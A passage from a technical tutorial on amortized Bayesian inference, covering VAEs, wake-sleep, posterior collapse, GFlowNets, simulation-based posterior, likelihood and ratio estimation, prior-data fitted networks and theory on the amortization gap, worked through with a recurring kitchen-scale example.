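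For example, let f(z) = z², with m = 1 and s = 1, so that the true slope with respect to m is 2. Both estimators average 2 over many draws, but the score-function estimator has a variance of 30 and the reparameterised one a variance of 4. Changing f to z² + 10 leaves the true slope and the reparameterised estimator unchanged, but raises the variance of the score-function estimator to 210. Subtracting a well-chosen constant, called a baseline, from f removes this added variance, and many refinements of the score-function estimator are more elaborate baselines. Rezende and colleagues also show that the variance of the score-function estimator grows in proportion to the number of hidden variables, while that of their Gaussian estimator stays bounded.

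### The loss for a Gaussian encoder

In the standard VAE the prior on each hidden variable is N(0, 1), and the encoder outputs a mean m_j and a variance s_j² for each one. The KL term then has an exact formula, and only the reconstruction term needs sampling. For one data point the quantity to maximise is

½ Σ_j (1 + log s_j² − m_j² − s_j²) + log p(x | z), with z_j = m_j + s_j ε_j

Kingma and Welling found that a single draw of ε per data point was enough with batches of 100 data points.

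The first scale can serve as a very small VAE, with z as its offset, p(x | z) = N(z, 1) and a reading of x = 2. Suppose the half-trained encoder outputs m = 0.8 and s² = 0.5. The terms of the ELBO are:

- KL term: ½ (0.8² + 0.5 − 1 − log 0.5) = 0.417
- Reconstruction term: −½ log 2π − ½ (1.2² + 0.5) = −1.889
- ELBO: −1.889 − 0.417 = −2.306

In this model log p(x) has a formula, which gives −2.266 at x = 2, so the bound is 0.040 too low. This difference is the KL divergence from N(0.8, 0.5) to the true posterior N(1, 0.5). A real VAE has no formula for log p(x), so the ELBO alone is not enough to determine how much of a low score comes from a poor encoder. Later experiments had to measure the gap between the ELBO and log p(x) separately.

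The gradient with respect to m is (x − z) − m. A draw of ε = 0.5 gives z = 1.15 and a gradient of 0.05, while ε = −0.5 gives z = 0.45 and a gradient of 0.75. The average over all draws is 0.4, so training moves m up towards 1. If the encoder computes m as wx, the chain rule multiplies this gradient by x, and the slope w rises too. Changing w also changes the encoder's output for all other readings, so what it learns from one data point carries over to the rest.

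### How the two methods compare

| | Wake-sleep | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence that trains the recognition network | Forward, KL(p ‖ q) | Reverse, KL(q ‖ p) |
| Data behind that divergence | Simulated by the current model | Real |
| Gradient of p(x, z) with respect to z | Not needed | Needed |
| Discrete hidden variables | Handled directly | Need an approximation or a noisier gradient |
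| Single objective for both networks | No | Yes, the ELBO |

Kingma and Welling compared the VAE with wake-sleep on images of digits and faces, using the same encoder for both and varying the number of hidden variables. The VAE converged considerably faster and reached a higher bound in every experiment. The bound was their main measure, and it somewhat favours the VAE because only the VAE maximises it directly. Rezende and colleagues used the same architecture for wake-sleep and their own model, and report negative log-probabilities of 91.3 and 87.3 respectively on a standard set of digit images, where lower is better. Their model's score fell to 86.6 when the encoder could represent correlations between hidden variables.

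They also found that the recognition network gave inaccurate posteriors for images it was not trained on unless they added noise to its inputs and samples during training. A recognition network trained on a finite set of real data can fail to generalise in this way. The sleep phase of wake-sleep avoids the problem by training on an unlimited supply of simulated data, but early in training those data don't yet resemble the real data.

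### Discrete variables and probabilistic programs

If z is a discrete choice, such as which digit an image shows, it cannot change by a small amount, so the reparameterisation trick does not apply directly. The doctoral thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2025) lists the usual workarounds. One can replace the discrete variable with a continuous approximation, accept the noise of the score-function estimator, or use a biased gradient. Wake-sleep needs none of these, since the sleep phase only evaluates log q at hidden values the model has already sampled.

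The difference matters most for probabilistic programs, which are programs that make random choices and serve as generative models. An if-statement in such a program may depend on a random choice, so different choices run different code. A continuous approximation might set a yes-or-no variable to 20% yes and 80% no, which forces the computer to run both branches and weight the results. Twenty such choices in a row give more than a million combinations, and a program that can call itself may have infinitely many.

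Le and colleagues compared training methods on a small grammar that generates English sentences, including the ambiguous "astronomers saw stars with telescopes". The hidden variable is the tree of grammatical choices behind a sentence, and the recognition network had to infer it. Wake-sleep learned both the grammar and the recognition network best, and its most probable trees matched the sentence. A method that maximises a tighter version of the ELBO, using several samples and an elaborate baseline, produced no matching trees. Reweighted training on the training sentences also did worse than wake-sleep, because a tree sampled at random almost never yields the right sentence, so the weights are very unreliable. The training sentences all came from the grammar itself, so the test favoured learning from simulated data.

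In the same study, adding samples steadily improved reweighted wake-sleep. The method based on the tighter ELBO got worse beyond about ten samples on a task of counting and locating digits in an image. A tighter bound improves the signal for the generative model but weakens it for the recognition network, and eventually the poor recognition network limits the generative model too.

### Posterior collapse

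A VAE can reach a good ELBO without using its hidden variables. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the decoder produces the same distribution over x whatever the value of z. The true posterior then equals the prior, because x carries no information about z. The encoder can match it by outputting the prior for every input, which makes the KL term zero. Inference is then exact, but z is not a useful representation of the data.

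The factory's readings, which follow N(0, 2), show why the ELBO does not prevent this. If the decoder is N(az, v), with a and v adjustable, the model generates readings from N(0, a² + v). Setting a = 1 and v = 1 gives the original model, in which z is the offset. Setting a = 0 and v = 2 gives a model in which z has no effect and all the variation is noise. Both models produce the same distribution of readings, so they fit the data equally well, and with a perfect encoder both have the same average ELBO, about −1.766.

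An imperfect encoder favors collapse. If the encoder's slope is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the average ELBO of the original model falls by 0.02, whereas the collapsed model's encoder only has to output a constant. The effect is larger when the decoder is powerful enough to model the data without z, as in many text models. Early in training, z carries little information about x, so using it barely improves reconstruction, while any departure from the prior increases the KL term. Both networks can therefore learn to ignore z before the decoder learns to use it. Common remedies are to phase in the KL term or to limit what the decoder can do without z.

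Wake-sleep can also remain in a collapsed state. If the decoder ignores z, training on its fantasies makes the recognition network output the prior, so the wake phase has no relationship between z and x to learn. The pull towards the prior can switch off every hidden variable, but it can also be useful because it switches off unneeded ones. Kingma and Welling found that adding superfluous hidden variables did not cause overfitting, and credited the regularising effect of the bound.

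### Sampling from a distribution known up to a constant

The posterior p(z | x) equals p(x, z) divided by p(x), a constant that is intractable to compute. The same problem arises in chemistry even without observed data, because an energy function gives the relative probability of each arrangement of a molecule but not the total over all arrangements. In both cases, the unnormalized probability of a proposed sample can be computed, but there are no samples from the target distribution to train a network on.

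A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to sample discrete objects that can be built in steps, such as graphs built by adding edges. Each finished object z has a reward R(z), and the aim is to produce z with probability proportional to R(z). In a Bayesian problem, the reward is p(z) p(x | z), the numerator of Bayes' rule.

Suppose a scale has a worn spring, a dirty plate or both, and the rewards for these explanations are 1, 1 and 2. The target probabilities are then 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The network starts with an empty list, adds one fault, and then either stops or adds the other, so it can reach "both" by two routes. If each route had a probability proportional to its reward, "both" would have a total probability of 4/6, or 2/3, instead of 1/2. Deleu explains that a standard approach from reinforcement learning has this bias whenever several routes lead to the same object.

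Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, correct for the routes with a second, backward policy. The forward policy P_F chooses the next action. The backward policy P_B starts from a finished object and chooses which action came last, and so on back to the start. The loss for one path is

L(path) = ( log [ C × P_F(path) / (R(z) × P_B(path | z)) ] )²

where C is a learned number and each policy's probability for the path is the product over its steps. In the example, the correct forward policy picks each fault first with probability 1/2 and then continues with probability 1/2, so each order leading to "both" has probability 1/4. The backward policy gives each order probability 1/2. With C = 4 the numerator is 4 × 1/4 = 1, the denominator is 2 × 1/2 = 1, and the loss is zero. If the network's estimate of C were 2, the loss would be (log ½)², or about 0.48.

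If the loss is zero on every path, the network samples exactly from the target. Zero loss means that C × P_F(path) = R(z) × P_B(path | z). The backward probabilities of all paths that end in z sum to one, so summing the equation over those paths gives C × P(z) = R(z), where P(z) is the probability that the network produces z. Summing over all objects then shows that C is the total reward, which in a Bayesian problem is the evidence. Training therefore also estimates this constant, which was unknown at the start.

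This loss is closely related to variational inference. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, prove that if the training paths come from the forward policy, the average gradient for that policy is twice the gradient of the reverse KL divergence between the forward and backward distributions over paths. The learned log C acts as a baseline, so it removes the kind of noise that the added constant of 10 caused in the earlier example. Because of this equivalence, a GFlowNet trained this way can miss a peak, as a single Gaussian did when fitted by reverse KL.

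Training can also use paths from other sources, provided that together they cover all the possibilities, because the correct policy has zero loss on every path. The paths can come from a more random version of the policy, or from good objects that some other search has found. Variational methods can also learn from such samples, but only by reweighting them, which adds noise. Whitammer and her co-authors argue that this freedom helps when the target has many separate peaks. In its review of related methods, *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) describes work that feeds Monte Carlo samples into GFlowNet training for this reason. However, *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) reports that directly minimising KL and related divergences, with better variance reduction, often made training converge faster than the squared loss did. *f-Trajectory Balance*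 (2026) extends the loss to a family of divergences and to language models.

GFlowNets share computation more narrowly than the recognition networks described above. Once trained on one reward function, a network can draw further samples from the corresponding distribution with little computation, but a new dataset changes the reward. To cover many datasets, the policy must also take the data as input.

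Much of the work in 2026 concerns continuous targets. Flow matching, a popular method for building image generators, trains a network to move points gradually from a simple distribution to the target. *Score-Calibrated Flow for Sampling from Unnormalized Densities* (2026) points out that this method needs samples from the target, which are unavailable here. *FUND* (2026) trains with the reverse KL divergence, but starts from a distribution with one peak and lets the peaks separate gradually, so that the sampler can follow each one. *Flow Sampling* (2026) constructs its training signal from the energy function. It cut the computation needed for training by at least half on large benchmarks for generating the three-dimensional shapes of molecules.

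## Training on simulated problems

When the generative model is a finished simulator, only the recognition network needs training. The sleep phase of wake-sleep is then enough on its own, because the simulated data come from the right model from the start. Papamakarios and Murray (2016), in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, developed this idea for simulators whose likelihood has no usable formula. The method now goes by the name of neural posterior estimation:

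1. Draw a parameter value θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that θ to produce data x.
3. Adjust the network's weights to raise log q(θ | x), the log density that the network assigns to the θ from step 1.
4. Repeat with more pairs until the loss, the average of −log q(θ | x), stops falling.

For the kitchen scales, suppose the network outputs N(wx, v). Over simulated scales, θ² averages 1, θx averages 1 and x² averages 2, so the squared error (θ − wx)² averages 1 − 2w + 2w². The loss is therefore

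L(w, v) = ½ log(2πv) + (1 − 2w + 2w²) / (2v)

The slope in w is zero at w = 1/2, whatever the value of v. The squared error then averages 1/2, so the slope in v is zero at v = 1/2. The exact posterior has these same values of w and v, although training used neither Bayes' rule nor a formula for the likelihood. A single pair can pull the network away from them. For example, an offset of 1.9 with a reading of 2 pulls the predicted mean above 1, but other scales with the same reading pull it back. These pulls balance when the predicted distribution matches the actual distribution of offsets among scales that read 2.

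The lowest possible loss here is 1.07, not zero, because the offset remains uncertain after a reading. At w = 0.4 the loss is 1.09. For a real simulator, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so a loss value alone does not show how accurate a network is. The difference between two networks' losses is still informative because it equals the difference in their average forward KL divergence from the posterior.

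Training with a different loss can make the network output a different summary of the posterior. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues explain that a network trained to minimise squared error outputs the posterior mean, and one trained with a quantile loss outputs a chosen quantile. For a reading of 2, networks for the 5% and 95% quantiles would output −0.16 and 2.16, giving a 90% interval for the offset without representing a density.

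### Datasets of different sizes

Suppose the inspector tests some scales once and others ten times. After n readings with sum S, the posterior is N(S/(n + 1), 1/(n + 1)), but a network with one input cannot take ten. *Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models* (Habermann, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to put a summary network in front of the inference network. A simple summary network applies the same function h to every reading and passes the sum of the results to the inference network. If h(x) = (x, 1), the sum is (S, n), which is all the posterior depends on. Adding also makes the answer independent of the order of the readings.

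In most models nobody knows the right summary, so training adjusts both networks together on the same loss. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, recommend convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks or transformers for time series. They also point out that handling more readings requires more simulation. A network that must handle up to ten readings needs up to ten simulated readings for each training offset.

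Grouped data are harder because the number of unknowns also varies. Suppose the scales come from several batches, each with its own mean offset drawn from a common distribution. Every added batch adds an unknown, which a network with a fixed number of outputs cannot handle. One can instead infer the parameters of the common distribution from all the data, and then infer each batch mean from those parameters and the batch's own readings. A single network can do the second step for every batch.

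Finding such a split by hand is laborious for complicated models. Habermann, Radev and colleagues (2026) automate it in *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure*, using the inversion algorithm of Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2013). The 2026 method draws two copies of each repeated group in the model's diagram, then reverses the arrows. If neither copy depends on the other in the reversed diagram, one network can serve all the groups. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm adds the variables. If it adds the batch means before the common distribution, the second mean depends on the first, just as the offsets of two scales from one batch did earlier. Even the simplest two-level model has five valid factorisations, and only two of them let one network handle the groups separately.

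Data from some study designs can't be divided into independent groups. If several people each label the same set of skin images, for example, every label depends on both a person and an image. The method then chooses the order that leaves the fewest unknowns dependent on other groups, and infers those unknowns one after another. The largest test used a four-level model of a British bird survey. The model had more than 6,500 parameters, and the results closely matched those of Stan, a standard MCMC program.

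### From a simple density to a complex one

A single Gaussian is too restrictive for many posteriors. Deistler and colleagues use the example of a ball that lands 13 metres away. The thrower could have used a low angle or a high one, but not one in between. To represent such posteriors, Papamakarios and Murray had their network output a mixture of Gaussians, each with its own weight, mean and covariance. With enough components and a large enough network, a mixture can approximate any posterior.

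Normalizing flows are now the more common choice. A flow is an invertible function f that turns θ into a variable z with a simple distribution p₀, usually N(0, 1). The data x determine the shape of f. The density of θ follows from the change-of-variables formula:

q(θ | x) = p₀(f(θ; x)) × |det ∂f(θ; x)/∂θ|

With a single parameter, the determinant is the slope of f. In the scales example, f(θ; x) = √2 (θ − x/2) gives the exact posterior. For a reading of 2, the density at θ = 1 is 0.399 × √2, or 0.564.

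A curved f can produce a posterior with separate peaks. The f that produces the earlier mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) has a slope of 0.63 at each peak and 0.011 at θ = 0. Where f is nearly flat, a wide range of θ corresponds to a narrow range of z and so receives little probability. The interval from θ = −1 to θ = 1 corresponds to values of z between about −0.03 and 0.03, which hold 2.3% of the probability. Sampling inverts f, so a draw of z = 0.5 becomes θ = 2.70, and z = −0.5 becomes θ = −2.70.

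With many parameters, f is a chain of simple invertible layers whose determinants are easy to compute. The log determinants add up, so the network can evaluate log q(θ | x) exactly, which is all that training requires. But every layer has to be invertible, which limits the choice of network.

Flow matching removes that restriction. It needs samples from the target distribution, and the simulator provides them because the θ in each simulated pair (θ, x) is an exact draw from the posterior given x. In a common version, each training step draws a pair, a noise value z and a time t between 0 and 1. The network receives x, t and the point (1 − t)z + tθ on the line from z to θ, and predicts the velocity θ − z. Many lines cross at the same point, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average velocity. Moving a noise value along the predicted velocity in small steps from t = 0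 to t = 1 turns it into a draw from the posterior.

Diffusion models instead learn the gradient of the log density at several levels of added noise. Both methods can represent complicated posteriors over many parameters, but each draw requires running the network many times. According to Deistler and colleagues, sampling takes seconds instead of milliseconds, and evaluating the density also takes more computation. They suggest starting with a normalizing flow, which tends to be easy to use when there are few parameters.

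### Learning a ratio or a likelihood instead

A classifier can replace the model of the posterior. Hermans, Begy and Louppe (2019), in *Likelihood-free MCMC with Amortized Approximate Ratio Estimators*, train a network d(x, θ) to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. For a matched pair, they draw θ from the prior and simulate x from it. For a mismatched pair, they keep the same x but draw a new θ. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible classifier outputs the probability that a pair is matched:

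d(x, θ) = p(x, θ) / [p(x, θ) + p(x) p(θ)]

Dividing d by 1 − d leaves the likelihood-to-evidence ratio:

d(x, θ) / [1 − d(x, θ)] = p(x | θ) / p(x)

By Bayes' rule, multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. For an offset of 1 and a reading of 2, the likelihood is 0.242 and the evidence is 0.104, so the ratio is 2.33 and the best classifier outputs 0.70. The prior density at 1 is also 0.242, so the posterior density is 0.242 × 2.33 = 0.564, as before. For an offset of −1 and the same reading, the best classifier outputs 0.04.

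Earlier classifiers compared each parameter value with one fixed reference value. Hermans and colleagues found that this worked poorly even on simple problems. If neither value could plausibly have produced a reading, the classifier had no similar training data and its output was arbitrary. Training on mismatched pairs avoids this, because their readings cover everything the model can generate. When the classifier is almost certain that a pair matches, its output d is so close to 1 that 1 − d rounds to zero, and the ratio d/(1 − d) can't be computed. Hermans and colleagues avoid this by using the network's value just before its final step, which is the log of the ratio.

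The network gives a ratio for any θ but does not draw samples, so each new dataset still needs an MCMC run. The learned ratio replaces the likelihood in the Metropolis-Hastings rule, so the run needs no new simulations. Neural likelihood estimation works the same way but trains a network to output a density over x for each θ.

| | Posterior network | Likelihood network | Ratio network |
|---|---|---|---|
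| Input | Data | Parameters | Both |
| Output | Distribution over parameters | Distribution over data | One number |
| Work for a new dataset | One pass, milliseconds | MCMC or variational inference, seconds to minutes | MCMC or variational inference, seconds to minutes |
| Several independent readings | Train on sets of readings | Multiply the outputs | Multiply the outputs |
| New prior | Usually retrain | Change the prior in the MCMC run | Change the prior in the MCMC run |
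| Crashed simulations | Discard | Must model the crashes | Must model the crashes |

If an offset makes the simulator crash nine times in ten and the researcher discards the crashed runs, a likelihood network treats the remaining runs as the full output for that offset and assigns each successful result ten times too much probability. A posterior network is unaffected, because offsets still occur in the correct proportions among successful runs with a given x.

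The factory that switched to a supplier with offsets from N(0, 4) needs to change the prior. The measurement noise is unchanged, so a likelihood network remains valid, but it was trained on few large offsets. Only 0.3% of the old offsets were more than 3 grams from zero, compared with 13% of the new ones. *PriorGuide* (2025) instead adapts a trained network to a new prior at the time of use.

Deistler and colleagues recommend a posterior network for more than about a hundred analyses, or when each answer is needed in under a second. They prefer likelihood or ratio networks when each dataset consists of many independent observations and simulations take a lot of compute. A researcher can also try all three on the same stored simulations, which Python packages such as sbi and BayesFlow make fairly easy. Agreement between the methods is some evidence that the result is right.

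### Spending the simulations on one observation

If a factory cares about only one scale, which read 6 grams, simulating offsets from the whole prior is inefficient because only about one simulated reading in 90,000 would be that high. Sequential methods start with a small batch from the prior, train a rough posterior network and evaluate it at the real observation. They then draw new parameters from that rough posterior, simulate again, retrain and repeat.

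The change of training distribution biases the network. If the parameters come from a proposal p̃(θ) instead of the prior p(θ), Papamakarios and Murray show that the network learns

q(θ | x) ∝ [p̃(θ) / p(θ)] × p(θ | x)

For the 6-gram scale, the true posterior is N(3, 1/2). If an early round finds it and the next round uses it as the proposal, the network learns N(4, 1/3), because the reading is counted twice, once in the proposal and once in the data. Multiplying the output by p(θ)/p̃(θ) restores N(3, 1/2). This correction can fail in practice, since if a poor fit gave a variance of 1 or more instead of 1/3, the result would not be a probability distribution. Later methods avoid the division by sampling from the prior but leaving out regions that the current estimate rules out. The prior keeps its shape inside the remaining region, so the ordinary loss still leads to the right posterior.

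Papamakarios and Murray compared training on the whole prior with sequential training on a problem with one unknown mean. Training on the whole prior took 10,000 simulations, and the network learned posteriors for a wide range of observations. Sequential training took 1,800, but the network was accurate only near its target observation. Deistler and colleagues estimate that sequential training typically needs at least ten times fewer simulations, especially when the prior is much wider than the posterior.

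Giving up reuse has other drawbacks. Checking calibration means analysing many simulated datasets with known answers, and a sequential method would have to start again for each one. A bad first round can also steer all later simulations to the wrong region, so Deistler and colleagues advise running more of the simulations early. The break-even formula shows when each approach makes sense. A sequential network must be retrained for every observation, so it suits one expensive, important dataset but not a million satellite measurements a day.

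### Predicting new data without the parameters

Often the parameters matter only for making predictions. For example, the inspector may want to predict a scale's next reading rather than estimate its offset. The posterior predictive distribution gives this prediction by averaging the forecasts for each possible offset, weighted by the posterior. For a scale that read 2, the offset follows N(1, 1/2) and the noise adds a variance of 1, so the next reading follows N(1, 3/2).

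A network can learn this forecast directly from simulated pairs of readings, each pair from one scale. It is trained to predict the second reading from the first, and the training data leave out the offset used to simulate each pair. If the network outputs N(wx, v) for a first reading x, its squared error averages 2 − 2w + 2w². This is smallest at w = 1/2, where it equals 3/2, so the loss is lowest at the correct forecast, N(x/2, 3/2). However, the forecast alone does not separate uncertainty about the offset from measurement noise.

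Neural processes, which Garnelo and colleagues introduced in 2018, apply this idea to learning functions. In the basic version, one network encodes each known input-output pair, and a second network uses the average of these encodings and a new input to predict a distribution over the new output. The networks are trained on many related functions to predict points hidden from them.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, replaced the averaging with a transformer and trained it only on synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior. They called the result a prior-data fitted network (PFN), the type to which TabPFN belongs. At each training step, they draw a whole dataset from the prior, hide some of its outputs and train the network to predict them. If D is the visible part of the dataset, x* a new input and y* its hidden output, the loss is

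L = E[−log q(y* | x*, D)]

The exact forecast minimises this loss for the same reason that the exact posterior minimises the sleep-phase loss. Given D and x*, y* follows the posterior predictive distribution p(y* | x*, D) under the prior, so L is the average forward KL divergence from that distribution to q, plus an entropy that does not depend on the network. The argument applies to datasets that the prior can generate, and it assumes that the network is flexible enough and that training reaches the minimum. PFNs are attractive because training only requires sampling datasets, so the prior can be over programs or neural networks that would be very hard to handle with MCMC.

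The transformer ignores the order of the data points, and its prediction for each new input depends on the data but not on the other new inputs. For a numerical output, Müller and colleagues divide the range into bars, and the network predicts the probability of each one. They choose the boundaries so that every bar is equally likely under the prior. The resulting histogram can take almost any shape, including one with several peaks.

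"Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference" first tests prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) on Gaussian processes, priors over functions for which the exact forecast has a formula. The PFN's forecasts and uncertainty bands were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the functions' smoothness and scale are unknown, there is no such formula, and the PFN scored better than two standard approximations. Not counting training time, it was over 200 times faster than the quicker approximation and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, MCMC.

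*Universal priors* (2026) compared a pretrained transformer's estimates with exact Bayesian ones in a setting where the prior is unknown but is one of a few candidates. With 2, 5 or 10 candidates, the difference between the two was small compared with the error that even the exact method makes because the prior is unknown.

Later work has also trained PFNs to output parameters, as in neural posterior estimation. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) trains them to output the share of each food in a diet. For each share, the network returns a histogram with 1,000 bins, half of them spaced to give more detail near 0 and 1.

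Simulated training can also supply targets that real data never contain. A patient either receives a drug or does not, so no dataset records both outcomes for the same person, but in a simulation both are known. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes networks trained on many such simulated processes and then applied to new datasets to estimate treatment effects. These estimates depend heavily on the prior. If every simulated process assumes that the recorded patient characteristics account for who gets treated, the network's estimates rely on the same assumption, which cannot be tested with the data.

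### The model as an input

Every network so far handles only one model or one prior. The simplest extension is the larger network that the factory could train before changing supplier, which takes the prior variance τ² as a second input. For each training example, the simulator draws τ², then an offset from N(0, τ²), then a reading x. The exact posterior mean is xτ²/(τ² + 1), so the network has to learn a slope in x of 1/2 at τ² = 1 and 0.8 at τ² = 4. When the supplier changes, the factory can then enter the new τ² without retraining the network.

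*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) recommends such context variables for checking how much a conclusion depends on the prior, which otherwise means refitting the model for each alternative prior. The package can also compare models. It simulates datasets from several candidates and trains a classifier to output the probability that each one produced the data. *BayesFlow* (Radev, Schmitt and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first version of the package, calls the range of data and context variables that a trained network can handle its scope of amortization.

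Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, train one network to strengthen a small clinical trial with data from an older one, but only as far as the two are comparable. They train it on simulated pairs of trials, some compatible, others with different patients or different outcomes for similar patients. The network takes about 8 milliseconds per pair, roughly a thousand times faster than the MCMC methods they compared it with. In the harder cases where outcomes had drifted, its bias was up to five times smaller than that of the best conventional method. However, the simulated mix of trials acts as a prior, so a network trained mostly on compatible pairs would borrow more readily than one trained on conflicting ones. Huang and colleagues also stress that the approximation holds only for mismatches the simulator covers.

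*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) also lets the type of model vary. The network's input is a list of factors, one for the prior and one for each observation. Each factor has a type, such as "Gaussian prior" or "yes-or-no likelihood", and numerical settings. The training loop draws a model m, then parameters θ from its prior, then data x, and trains the network to maximise the average of log q(θ | x, m). The earlier argument still holds, so the best network returns the posterior for each model in the training range.

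The design imitates how Gaussian factors combine. Each factor contributes a precision (one over the variance) and a precision times a mean, and these contributions are added together. For the scale that read 2, the prior contributes (1, 0) and the reading contributes (1, 2). The total is (2, 2), which gives a variance of 1/2 and a mean of 2/2 = 1. For the new supplier, only the prior's entry in the list changes, to (1/4, 0), and the total of (1.25, 2) gives a variance of 0.8 and a mean of 1.6.

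Other kinds of factor do not add up so neatly. Suppose the inspector records only whether a scale reads too high or too low. If other tests already place the offset near 3 grams, "too high" is no surprise and adds little, but if the offset is probably near zero, it is informative. The contribution of one factor therefore depends on the others. Ko and Domke handle this in three stages:

- An encoder turns each factor into an array of numbers in a common format. A small adapter handles what is specific to each factor type, and a larger network does the rest for all types.
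- Transformer layers let the factors exchange information, and the network then adds up the arrays.
- A decoder converts the total into the mean and precision matrix of a Gaussian posterior.

The same weights apply to every parameter and every pair of parameters, so the network accepts models of different sizes. Ko and Domke trained it on models with up to 16 parameters and 256 observations, using three types of prior and four types of likelihood, in under a day on one graphics processor. To add a type that was not in the training data, they trained only a new adapter, which took about five hours. A later step can reweight the network's samples using the exact prior and likelihood, with a little extra computation per problem.

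The list format also limits the system to models with one set of shared parameters and independent observations, so it cannot describe the batches of scales, which have a separate mean for each batch. The Gaussian output cannot represent a distribution with two peaks. Other systems accept broader descriptions of the model. The TabPFN-based method of Vetter and colleagues, for instance, takes a table of simulations. Ko and Domke also discuss a 2022 system by Wu and Goodman that takes the text of a probabilistic program as input. It accepts almost any model but needs fitting to each task before it matches the accuracy of MCMC, and this fitting uses some of the computation that amortization saves.

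## What has been proved about the error

A recognition network can return the wrong posterior because the family of distributions it can output does not contain the true one, or because the network does not output the best member of that family. Only the second error comes from sharing one network across problems. Research on VAEs formally defined both errors.

### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

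Take one data point x and hold the generative model fixed. Let q be the network's output for x, and let q* be the member of the same family with the highest ELBO for x. Adding and subtracting the ELBO of q* gives

log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)]

The first bracket is the approximation gap, KL(q* ‖ p(z | x)). The second is the amortization gap, KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − KL(q* ‖ p(z | x)). The approximation gap can't be negative because no KL divergence is, and the amortization gap can't be negative because q* has the highest ELBO by definition. The two gaps add up to the difference between log p(x) and the ELBO, which *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) calls the inference gap.

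When the inspector recorded the size of an error but not its sign, the posterior had peaks at −3 and 3. The best single Gaussian covers one peak and has a reverse KL divergence of 0.69, which is the approximation gap. If the network outputs N(3.5, 1) instead of N(3, 1), the divergence is 0.82, so the amortization gap is 0.13. More training can remove the amortization gap, but removing the approximation gap requires a more flexible family, such as a normalizing flow. The half-trained encoder that put the first scale's mean at 0.8 had only an amortization gap, of 0.040, because the Gaussian family contained the posterior.

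Over a whole dataset, the amortization gap comes from the order of maximising and averaging. As *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) explains, separate optimisation maximises the ELBO for each data point and then averages the results, while a shared network finds the weights that maximise the average. The first average is always at least as high as the second.

### When the amortization gap can be zero

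Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, worked out which models allow a shared network to match separate optimisation exactly. Each data point x_n has its own hidden variable z_n, all of them may depend on a further unknown that they share, and the approximation treats the unknowns as independent. Let ν_n* be the parameters of the best approximation for z_n, such as a mean and a variance. The gap is zero if the network computes a function f with

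f(x_n) = ν_n* for every n

A function can map every data point to its best approximation only if data points with equal values have equal best approximations. Margossian and Blei prove that this condition holds for simple hierarchical models, in which each x_n depends only on its own z_n and the shared unknown, and the z_n are independent given the shared unknown. The model behind a standard VAE has this form. Margossian and Blei also prove the converse, that if a model's structure guarantees such a function for every choice of distributions, the model must be a simple hierarchical model.

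Suppose the inspector's test weight has an unknown error b that shifts every reading, and nothing is known about b beforehand. Reading n then follows N(b + z_n, 1), where z_n is the scale's offset. The best Gaussian for z_n has mean (x_n − x̄)/2 and variance 1/2, where x̄ is the average of all the readings. Every reading helps to estimate b and so affects every answer, but only through x̄, which is the same for every scale. A network that receives only x_n can therefore store x̄ in its weights. It has to learn three numbers, a slope, an intercept and a variance, whether there are fifty scales or 10,000.

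Suppose the inspector tests one scale every day and its offset drifts, so that z_n follows N(z_{n−1}, 1). This is a hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state depends on the one before. In a long series, a reading of 2 surrounded by other readings of 2 gives a posterior mean of 2, while the same reading surrounded by zeros gives 0.89. A network that receives only x_n gives both days the same answer, so it cannot be right for both. Margossian and Blei prove that, for some hidden Markov models, no input short of the entire dataset closes the gap. They argue that the same is true of hidden Markov models in general and of Gaussian processes.

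The gap can be tiny even when it is never zero. In the drifting-scale example, readings more than five days away carry under 0.5% of the total weight, so the gap would be almost zero for a network that receives an eleven-day window. In some other models, a slightly wider input is enough to close the gap. For example, if each offset depends on the previous day's reading instead of the previous offset, a network that receives the current and previous days' readings can match separate optimisation exactly.

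The function f is also specific to one dataset. With a different test weight, x̄ changes and the stored intercept is wrong. The theorem therefore covers sharing only among the data points of one dataset, and Margossian and Blei leave accuracy on new data as an open question.

### Neural processes that imitate Gaussian processes

Neural processes share computation across datasets, and their forecasts can be compared with the exact forecasts of Gaussian processes. Suppose a scale's error changes smoothly with temperature, and an inspector who has tested it at n temperatures wants to predict its error at another. Under a Gaussian process prior, the errors at any set of temperatures follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance between any two of them. Computing the exact forecast takes time proportional to n³, while a neural process that averages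 its encodings of the n measurements (mean pooling) takes time proportional to n.

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) bounds the forward KL divergence from the exact forecast to the network's. It covers latent neural processes, in which the average encoding determines a Gaussian distribution over hidden variables z, and a decoder turns z into a forecast. Young traces the error to three sources, called label contamination, the information bottleneck and the amortization gap.

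Label contamination concerns the variance of the forecast. In a Gaussian process with a known kernel, this variance depends on which temperatures the inspector tested and not on the readings. In a neural process the readings enter the average encoding, so they can change the variance as well. Young measures how much the network's variance fluctuates when the readings change and the temperatures stay the same, and bounds this by

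constant × (σ²/n + κ)

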